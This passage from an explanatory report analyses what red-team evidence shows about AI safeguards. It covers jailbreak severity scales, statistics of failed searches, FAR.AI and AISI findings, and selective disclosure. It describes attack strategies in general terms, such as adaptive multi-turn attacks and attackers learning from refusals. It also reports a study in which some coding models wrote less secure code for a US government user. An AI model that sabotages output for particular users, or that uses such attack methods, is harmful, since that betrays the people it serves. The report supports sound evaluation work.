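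Now suppose 20 teams search without your knowledge and publish only successes. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 0.88, even against the strong model, and 1 − 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or 0.999, against the weak one. A published success therefore multiplies the odds that the model is weak by only 1.14, because you would probably have heard of one in either case.

If you knew that exactly 20 teams had searched and only one had succeeded, the same finding would be evidence in the developer's favor, because about six teams would usually have succeeded against a weak model.

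| What you learn | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one team you were watching succeeded | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| At least one of 20 unseen teams succeeded | 0.88 | 0.999 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Exactly one of 20 known teams succeeded | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

With 20 known teams, you would need at least four successes before the evidence pointed towards a weak model.

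These calculations assume that the teams succeed or fail independently, but real red-teamers read the same papers and try many of the same techniques. If all 20 teams run the same attack and succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is again 0.1 or 0.3, and the ratio is 3. If their methods overlap so much that 20 teams are equivalent to five independent ones, the chances are 0.41 and 0.83, and the ratio is about 2. Overlap therefore makes one published success more informative than it would be with 20 independent teams, where the ratio is 1.14, at least if the teams overlap equally against both kinds of model.

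Repeated successes are also less informative when the teams' methods overlap. Two independent successes by teams you were watching would multiply the odds by nine, but if both teams used the same trick, the second would add little evidence.

The probabilities here are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real model. But so many people were attacking Fable 5 in its first week, including government testers, bounty hunters and Amazon's researchers, that one narrow success was likely even if the safeguards were strong.

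### When one finding is strong evidence

A finding is strong evidence of weak safeguards when a well-protected model would rarely have produced it. In the extreme case, a developer claims that nobody can jailbreak its model, and one genuine jailbreak refutes the claim no matter how many people were trying. But every model has some jailbreak, so the success shows less about the safeguards than about how carefully the developer makes claims.

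A universal jailbreak is usually much better evidence that a model is weak than a narrow one. Suppose a team has a 0.001 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a strong model and a 0.05 chance in a weak one. If you watched that one team, its success would multiply the odds that the model is weak by 50. If 20 such teams searched independently and you saw only what they published, one success would still multiply the odds by about 32, because hidden failures make much less difference when successes are rare.

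How much one universal jailbreak shows about a model's safety depends on what testers count as universal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the word only for added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. FAR.AI's threshold, success on three quarters of the requests in one subject, is probably easier to meet. When the threshold is easier to meet, strong models will fail more often, so each failure shows less about a model's safety.

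The effort behind a finding matters for the same reason. Suppose a team needs 10 hours on average to break a weak model and 1,000 hours to break a strong one, with a constant chance of success each hour. A success within six hours has a probability of 45% against the weak model and 0.6% against the strong one, so it multiplies the odds that the model is weak by about 75. A success within 5,000 hours is almost certain against both, so it barely changes those odds.

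CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That speed counts against the model's safeguards. But the institute employs some of the most capable attackers in the field, so its time should be compared with how long the same people would need on a well-protected model. The result would count much more heavily against the safeguards if an amateur had found the jailbreak that quickly.

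A minor finding can also expose a major fault. Suppose Mara gets her lemon tart recipe because the developer forgot to connect the dessert filter to its phone app. She asked for only one recipe, but anyone with the app can get any dessert recipe. Her finding also shows that nobody properly tested the filter on the phone app before launch, which casts doubt on the developer's other tests.

FAR.AI makes a similar argument about real models. It calls the weaknesses it found preventable, because people had already documented the techniques and other developers already defended against them. Such failures are evidence about the developer's preparation as well as the model. A successful attack using a previously unknown technique would be much weaker evidence about that preparation.

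### How Anthropic's draft rates a jailbreak

A developer that receives a report also has to decide how urgent it is. For ordinary software flaws, security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for hacking jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale, which is very similar to CJS. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's scale in detail. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped develop the new scale.

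| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain: from 0 for nothing new to 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences | Capability gain: from 0 for nothing new to 3 for abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Breadth: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability, higher for many targets or techniques | Capability scope: from 0 for one action or target to 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
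| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponization: low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, high if it works almost at once | Ease of deployment: from 0 if an expert must steer it to 3 if a novice can start an automated attack |
| How easy is it to obtain? | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: from 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment to 3 if anyone can look it up |

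Under Anthropic's draft, a rating takes up to four steps:

1. The assessor scores capability gain. If the score is zero, the process ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational".
2. Otherwise, the assessor scores the other three axes.
3. The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.
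4. The assessor may raise the level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a particularly dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that people are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

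Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of Anthropic's hypothetical cases, somebody jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to discover Log4Shell, which no other tool can find. Both jailbreaks are high-severity. In a third case, somebody gets a present-day model to do essentially the same thing, but the jailbreak is CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

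### How the Forum's scale differs

The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two measures of ease under likelihood. An assessor scores each from 0 to 3 and combines the scores into a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for this rating. An easy, well-known jailbreak therefore cannot rate highly if it gives attackers nothing new, and a very powerful one cannot rate too low just because it is narrow or hard to use.

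The floor deals with a weakness of simply adding up the scores. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. Most people would worry more about the first, expert-level jailbreak. Anthropic relies on the assessor's power to raise the level in such cases.

Neither scale applies to lemon tarts, so suppose Mara attacks a coding assistant instead. She finds a prompt that makes it locate one flaw that free scanners already detect in an open-source program. Mara has posted the prompt on X, and a novice can paste it in and leave the assistant to do the rest.

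Under Anthropic's draft, her jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even though anyone can find and use it. On the Forum's scale, it scores 0 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 3 for ease of deployment and 3 for ease of discovery. The two 3s don't raise the final rating because capability gain is 0.

Now suppose that scanners miss the flaw, only a leading expert could have found it, and thousands of hospitals run the program. Mara's prompt and the weakness it exploits in the assistant's safeguards are the same as before. Capability gain could reach 4 on Anthropic's draft and 3 on the Forum's scale, so the final rating would be much higher on both, even though breadth and scope stay at zero. Anthropic could raise its rating further, because a critical new flaw in widely used software is one of its reasons for doing so.

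### Who does the scoring?

The result depends heavily on the score for capability gain, and the company whose model failed will often be the one assigning it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same conflict of interest in the bounties. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but a developer that scores capability gain as zero never has to consider the other axes. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique got from Fable 5, which would justify a score at or near zero.

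Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem. It would prefer the owner to be a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author has an interest in this recommendation as a founding member of that scoring project.

Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its six members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests, was not a member.

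Anthropic replies that any way of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but that developers and governments still need a common way to talk about them. It has asked academics, companies, governments and civil society for criticism. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft despite their concerns. They want an independent expert to hear appeals against a developer's rating. If the developer overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision and include it in the developer's published statistics. Even without these changes, a public rubric improves on the hidden ones that bounty programmes use, because anyone who has the evidence can repeat the scoring.

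CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models. They would rate how universal it is, how dangerous its output is, how many people can obtain it, and its "depth". A jailbreak that works for only one answer has less depth than one that keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Neither Anthropic nor the Forum scores depth separately. On Fable 5, the UK institute progressed from single answers to several steps of a malicious task, which would count as more serious on CNAS's scale.

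### Should the rating fall when other models improve?

Both scales measure capability gain against what attackers can already use, so the baseline rises as other tools improve. This is reasonable, because blocking one model from giving help that criminals can get from a free scanner protects almost nobody and inconveniences the people who defend software. Anthropic argues that when many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

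But a rating can then fall even if the safeguards don't improve. Tom's Hardware points out that a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. A developer that reports fewer severe jailbreaks each year may have better safeguards, or its competitors may have released more capable models.

The baseline also depends on other developers' safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic. An attacker gains little from it, because criminals already sell that service and other models with fewer safeguards will help. If every developer reasons this way, no single jailbreak appears to matter, yet attackers would lose a great deal if all the developers fixed their models. FAR.AI's results make this a practical concern, since an attacker who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5.

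The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a partial answer. It stresses that a score of zero on the scales does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still handle it under their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already described the choice of baseline as an open question that shared practices might help to resolve.

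A moving baseline suits a developer deciding which report to deal with today. It is less suitable for judging whether a safety claim was true, because that depends on the tools that existed when the developer made the claim. A rating would be more useful if it included the date and the names of the tools and models the assessor used for comparison.

### A low rating can come from a serious weakness

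Severity ratings measure what an attacker gains, but judging a safety claim also requires knowing how the attacker produced the failure. Mara's jailbreak of the coding assistant was rated CJS-0 when free scanners could detect the flaw. It would still be strong evidence that the developer's testing was poor if she had found it in ten minutes with a technique the developer claimed to have blocked. A critical jailbreak that took a team of specialists six months might reveal very little about the testing.

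Anthropic can raise a severity rating when, for example, a weakness will take a long time to fix or combines with others. Its published examples of reasons to raise a rating do not include a failure of the developer's own testing, although it says the list is not complete. The omission is reasonable for a scale used to set priorities, since a weakness that reveals careless testing may not need an urgent fix. But a developer that publishes only its severity ratings can truthfully report a year of minor jailbreaks without disclosing how easily people found them.

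### Other harms and other settings

Both scales cover only hacking. That was probably a natural place to start, because every member of the Frontier Model Forum already treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Neither scale has a level for a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, although many people would consider that worse than most hacking jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for similar scales for other catastrophic risks and suggest that developers draw on existing standards such as BioTIER, the test on which Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts.

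The scales also leave out where the model is deployed and whether anybody is using the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber compares them to CVSS, which has the same gaps, and cites research in which choosing software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

0DIN, Hall's bounty firm, has a scale that covers more kinds of harm. Its subjects include illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The final score runs from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, it combines the share of developers affected (weighted 25%), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects for which the technique works (30%) and how fully the output matches the prohibited content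 (30%). A jailbreak that affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and produces an 80% match scores 6.95.

This formula has no baseline, so a jailbreak's score does not fall when other tools become equally capable. A wide-ranging jailbreak can score highly even if everything it produces is already in a public library. The formula measures how widely safeguards failed, whereas Anthropic and the Forum rate how much an attacker gained.

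## What does it show when testers report no universal jailbreak?

A universal jailbreak is usually strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, so it is good news when testers find none, though how good depends on how they searched. A failed search shows that attacks like the ones they tried seldom work on that version of the model. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack, and hardly any evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A clean result is better treated as a rough minimum for the effort that attackers using similar methods will probably need.

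### How much do 1,000 failures rule out?

Suppose Mara tests 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, picked at random from a very long list, on the cooking assistant. None of them is universal. She wants to know what share of the list could still be universal jailbreaks.

If a share *p* of the list works, each pick fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, the upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time:

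(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Mara's 1,000 failures, the bound is 0.3%. If more than 0.3% of the list worked, a search as long as hers would find at least one success at least 95% of the time.

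A developer could honestly report finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker who ran a script for longer could still find one. If 0.1% of the list works, 1,000 picks will miss every universal jailbreak 37% of the time (0.999<sup>1000</sup>), while 3,000 picks will include at least one 95% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 attempts without a success.

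The rule also holds only if the attempts are independent, attackers will draw from the same list, and the tester notices every success. If Mara's 1,000 prompts are really 20 ideas with 50 rewordings each, she may have made closer to 20 independent attempts, which would raise the bound to about 14%.

A failed search also shifts the odds much less than a successful one. In the earlier example, a team had a 0.05 chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a weak model and a 0.001 chance in a strong one. A success multiplied the odds that the model was weak by 50, but a failure would multiply the odds that it was strong by only 1.05 (0.999 ÷ 0.95). If 20 independent teams all found nothing, the odds that it was strong would be multiplied by 2.7, provided you knew about all 20 teams and each would have reported a success.

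### Attackers who learn from refusals

Real attackers seldom choose their attempts at random. A tester who tries 1,000 of the 10,000 possible codes on a four-digit lock has a 10% chance of opening it, and may conclude that a thief would need thousands of guesses. But if the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief who listens needs at most 40. The tester's failures are a poor guide to what that thief can do, because the thief's chance of success rises with each attempt.

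An attacker may be able to tell from a refusal which part of a request caused the block, and then change only that part. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

The security company Cisco compared single prompts with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks in conversations. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that the attack success rate rose from 2.19% with single prompts to 11.16% in conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4.

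Some of that rise may come from having more tries. Ten independent prompts that each work 2.74% of the time would succeed at least once in 24% of cases, even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. Three Amazon models even resisted attacks better in the conversations than against single prompts. Cisco's results show that a low success rate for single prompts can badly understate how often a persistent attacker will succeed, but they don't isolate the effect of learning.

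### FAR.AI's search in detail

FAR.AI's leaderboard is unusually useful because its researchers published how they searched as well as what they found. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put the number of valid combinations of their techniques, or recipes, at more than 100 million. Software assembled 1,000 recipes at random, and one experienced red-teamer wrote 500 by hand.

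The researchers tried the recipes on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half asked for dangerous technical details without giving a purpose, and the other half made the harmful purpose plain.

Running every recipe on every request would have cost too much, so each recipe was first tested on eight requests per subject. Recipes that worked on at least half of them were tested on 24 new ones, and those that also passed that round were tested on all 72. A recipe had to reach the 75% threshold on the full set to count as universal. An answer counted as a success only if automated graders judged that it complied with the request, was relevant to it and contained enough of the harmful content.

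| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random recipes | Universal, of 500 expert recipes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Fable 5 and Sol, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of random recipes that work. That is well below Gemini's 1.8%, so finding no working recipes for either model is evidence of stronger safeguards. But 0.3% of 100 million recipes is 300,000, and a search of this size could have missed all of them.

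A random search can understate the danger. The expert's hand-written recipes were 12 times as likely to be universal as the random ones on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The same expert found no universal recipe for Fable 5 or Sol, which is stronger evidence of their resistance than the 1,000 random failures, although the rule of three doesn't strictly apply to recipes that a person chose.

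### What the $14,200 means

The costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That average is undefined for a model with no successes. For Fable 5 and Sol, the researchers instead used the rule of three, which replaces zero observed successes with about three in the formula. This gave a minimum average cost of $14,200.

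The minimum therefore depends on the length of the search as well as the quality of the safeguards. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many recipes and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times higher for the same models. The minimum also applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did; an expert who charges $300 an hour and finds a universal jailbreak in six hours costs $1,800.

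FAR.AI also estimated that finding just one jailbreak and confirming that it works reliably would cost an attacker $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the subject. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI put the cost of a hacking jailbreak on Grok at $24, apparently using the simple average, while the more careful estimate is $206. FAR.AI also wrote there that the $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every subject, but the technical report has no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

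### The limits of FAR.AI's test

People who checked 600 answers found that the automated graders had missed 24% of the genuine successes, and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of a recipe's successes, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, which is below the threshold. They can't have missed that large a share for every recipe, because FAR.AI counted ten biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but the published counts are probably somewhat low.

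This is less likely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol. The human check included 200 answers from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the checkers found no genuine jailbreaks among them.

The researchers' omissions matter more. They sent each recipe as a single chat message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and did not test the models as agents. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They also excluded every method that adjusts an attack based on the model's responses, because these cost too much to run on so many recipes. Timm and colleagues write that such adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. Adaptive methods are therefore the most likely to have changed the result for Fable 5 and Sol.

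The two models may also have done well partly because their developers knew FAR.AI's techniques. FAR.AI does private testing before release, so some developers may already have trained their safeguards against those techniques. It also gave the companies an unredacted version of the report before publication. Sharing it was responsible, but it would make a clean result on the same attacks next year weaker evidence. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard and the attacks.

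Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI did not measure how much its jailbreaks would help an attacker. But all the requests concerned weapons or hacking, and nearly half of one person's recipes worked on Gemini, so differences in severity are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards.

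### What AISI found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

AISI's tests of OpenAI's models had very different results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because the system it received had a configuration problem.

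FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later and found no universal jailbreak. This does not confirm that OpenAI's repair worked, because FAR.AI used its own attacks, mostly built from public techniques, and did not repeat AISI's attack.

OpenAI reports near the end of GPT-5.6 Sol's system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often developing them within hours. Some kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

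Many readers will miss these results. The card opens with a list of the six most important things to know about the models. The list includes OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching but not AISI's success.

OpenAI aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to discover a universal jailbreak. AISI's testers needed only a few hours, but like the four private organisations, they could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the filters' labels, and they also had the exact wording of the policy. According to the show notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Gleave on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If both figures are right, the AISI testers' inside access may explain much of the difference.

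AISI's earlier work suggests that safeguards have improved a great deal, even though none has withstood its testing. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time AISI needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A developer could reasonably cite that increase as progress, and it is more informative than a statement of whether testers succeeded.

### Why did FAR.AI and AISI get different results on Sol?

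The subject can't explain the different results, because both organisations tested hacking. But they define "universal" differently. Davies, who works at AISI, describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process over many interactions, whereas FAR.AI counted answers to separate requests. AISI's standard sounds harder to meet, which makes its success more surprising. Still, a jailbreak AISI built for long hacking tasks might do badly on FAR.AI's list of questions.

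The two groups also attacked different versions. AISI's published results predate the 9 July launch, while FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks it knew about. Those repairs may have helped, but AISI had kept finding new universal jailbreaks as OpenAI improved the system, so it is unlikely that the last repair before FAR.AI's test eliminated them.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups searched differently. AISI's experts changed their attacks as they went and could see in detail what the safeguards were doing, while FAR.AI sent attack recipes that it had fixed in advance. The adaptive methods that Timm and colleagues chose not to use include one that AISI developed.

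Nobody has published experiments that would separate these causes, such as AISI's team attacking the public version from ordinary accounts or FAR.AI running its recipes on the version AISI tested before launch. The results so far are compatible. A criminal using known tricks would probably fail against Sol, while a team with AISI's skill and access would probably find a universal jailbreak within a day or two.

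### What do "700,000 GPU-hours" and "thousands of hours" add?

The 700,000 GPU-hours are roughly what 1,000 chips would use in a month. The search produced the universal jailbreak that OpenAI tried on CyberGym before and after its repairs. The card's text gives the general kinds of search OpenAI used, but not how many candidates it tried or how many universal jailbreaks it found.

Without those numbers, you can't tell how hard the jailbreaks were to find. If 700,000 hours produced one success, this kind of search is extremely expensive for an attacker, but if they produced a thousand, each took an average of 700 hours, which many criminals could afford. Computing time is also a poor measure of attempts, because training an AI attacker may use a lot of it before the first real attack. The figure does show that OpenAI took the search seriously.

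Hours of human work are closer to what an attacker would spend, and the rule of three also applies to them if every hour has the same chance of success. If "thousands of hours" of testing on Fable 5 meant 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the upper bound would be one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, if 10,000 customers each spent an hour trying, as many as ten might succeed. In practice, an hour from a casual customer is much less likely to produce a jailbreak than an hour from a specialist, and anyone's first hour probably goes on ideas that everyone else has tried. Readers therefore can't interpret the total without knowing who did the testing.

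Before Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, it invited outsiders to attack a prototype. The classifiers are filters that it trains from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. By Anthropic's account, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. That result did not last once the company opened a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

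The public challenge took about 3,700 hours, not much longer than the private search, though nearly twice as many people took part. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour search will miss them 44% of the time, so the private search's result could easily have been luck. The challenge also used a later version, which refused fewer harmless requests, so it did not strictly refute what Anthropic had reported about the prototype. But it did show that "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" does not mean "practically unbreakable".

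Anthropic kept working on the filters and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of such work on layered safeguards. A developer that goes on to improve its system may benefit more from failing a public challenge than from passing a private one.

### Fable 5 since the launch

Anthropic's June statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak applied to Fable 5 as it was at launch. FAR.AI tested the model after it returned to service with a new classifier, so that result applies to a somewhat different system. Neither result covers successors such as Fable 5.2. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's December tests found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but this is a general observation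 about current models, not a universal jailbreak of Fable.

A remark by Gleave comes closer to contradicting Anthropic. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, with enough effort, testers can still find a universal jailbreak in each of the four models on the leaderboard. He didn't give a model version, subject or number of hours, so outsiders can't check the claim. But he runs the organisation that reported finding no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 and Sol, and he evidently doesn't think that result means none exist.

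Gleave has become more optimistic about safeguards. He spent much of a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks that, with the right technology, developers can gain it against people who want detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation.

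## How do unreported results distort comparisons between models?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that FAR.AI could compare four models because it tested them under identical conditions. Most public findings come from red-teamers who attacked different models for different lengths of time and decided separately what to publish. A count of each model's known jailbreaks therefore reflects those decisions as well as the quality of its safeguards. The count can be badly misleading under selective disclosure, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show.

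### From flaws to published findings

On average, the number of findings that the public sees is:

published findings = flaws present × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose two cooking assistants, Whisk and Ladle, each have 100 flaws, and red-teamers detect 30% of them. Whisk's developer lets red-teamers publish, and 80% of the flaws they detect become public. Ladle's developer makes them sign an NDA, and only 10% become public. In the last column, Ladle has twice as many flaws.

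| | Whisk | Ladle | Ladle with twice the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws present | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flaws detected (30%) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Chance of publication | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Published findings | 24 | 3 | 6 |

If Whisk and Ladle have the same number of flaws, Whisk looks eight times as bad. If Ladle has twice as many, its published count is still a quarter of Whisk's. Red-teamers would have to find 240 flaws in Ladle for the published counts to match.

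A reader who knew what share of detected flaws each developer publishes could correct for it, since six published findings at a 10% rate imply about 60 detected flaws. But developers seldom reveal these rates. If a reader knew only that Ladle's rate was between 5% and 40%, its six findings could represent anywhere from 15 to 120 detected flaws, so Ladle might be safer than Whisk or far more dangerous.

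A comparison can be fair even when disclosure rates are low, as long as they are equal. If both developers published 10% of their findings, the public would see an average of three for Whisk and six for the worse version of Ladle, which is the right order. But counts this small are noisy, and about 19% of the time Ladle's would be no higher than Whisk's.

The share of flaws that testers detect also varies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. If Ladle's red-teamers were so rushed that they detected only 15% of its 200 flaws, the public would again see three findings, the same number as if the model had half as many flaws. Hall's low jailbreak count for Fable 5 has a similar weakness, because people had had little time to design attacks for that model.

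The formula also gives all flaws equal weight. If Ladle's developer lets red-teamers publish only harmless findings, the six that appear will be mild as well as few, and a reader who studies them will be even more reassured.

### Which models do people test?

Testers can't report flaws in models they haven't tested, and they don't choose models at random. Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that President Trump's AI Action Plan requires federal testing of frontier models from China. A government has good reasons to study foreign models that its citizens use. But if it publishes more reports on Chinese models than on American ones, the public will learn of more flaws in the Chinese models even if both groups are equally weak.

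Private testers make similar choices. In May 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. It told the models they were working for various users, including a US government agency. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws for the US government than for a neutral user, while Claude wrote safer code. Booz Allen recommended that the government block Chinese models by default.

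Claude was the only American model in the test, so readers can't tell whether its behaviour is typical of American models. Nationality was also a poor guide to overall security, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest total vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and does not claim that anyone inserted the flaws deliberately.

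### Which tests do developers report?

Developers choose which results to present when they launch a model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined how much those choices overlap. They recorded every benchmark, or standard test, mentioned in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, has 231 benchmarks.

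About 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single launch. A few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond, were widely used, but for most of the others, readers had no results to compare between developers. Baack and colleagues also found that developers described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities, depending on how they were presenting the model.

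These figures don't prove that developers hid bad results. A developer may use an unusual test because its model does something unusual, or because the test is new. The dataset also leaves out system cards, where developers put most of their safety results, and its popular benchmarks measure abilities such as mathematics. But safety results have the same problem. OpenAI reported how often GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, while Anthropic reported the share of short hacking tasks that its own automated attacker completed with Fable 5. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't help anyone decide which model is harder to jailbreak.

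A developer can run one test many times and report only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. They found that a few large developers could enter many private variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The website's operators disputed several of the paper's claims.

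Even if all 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard deviations above the average. The same would happen in safety tests. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against each of 27 equally safe versions of a model, and the developer tries 200 attacks on each. The lowest measured rate will be about 6% on average, and a developer that published only that rate would appear to have cut its failures by 40%. Singh's paper shows that private testing on this scale happens when a ranking matters commercially, but it concerns capability rankings and isn't evidence that anyone does this with jailbreak tests. A developer that picks its safest variant has done nothing wrong, provided it tests that variant again before publishing a rate.

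### Does CAISI publish comparable results for Chinese and American models?

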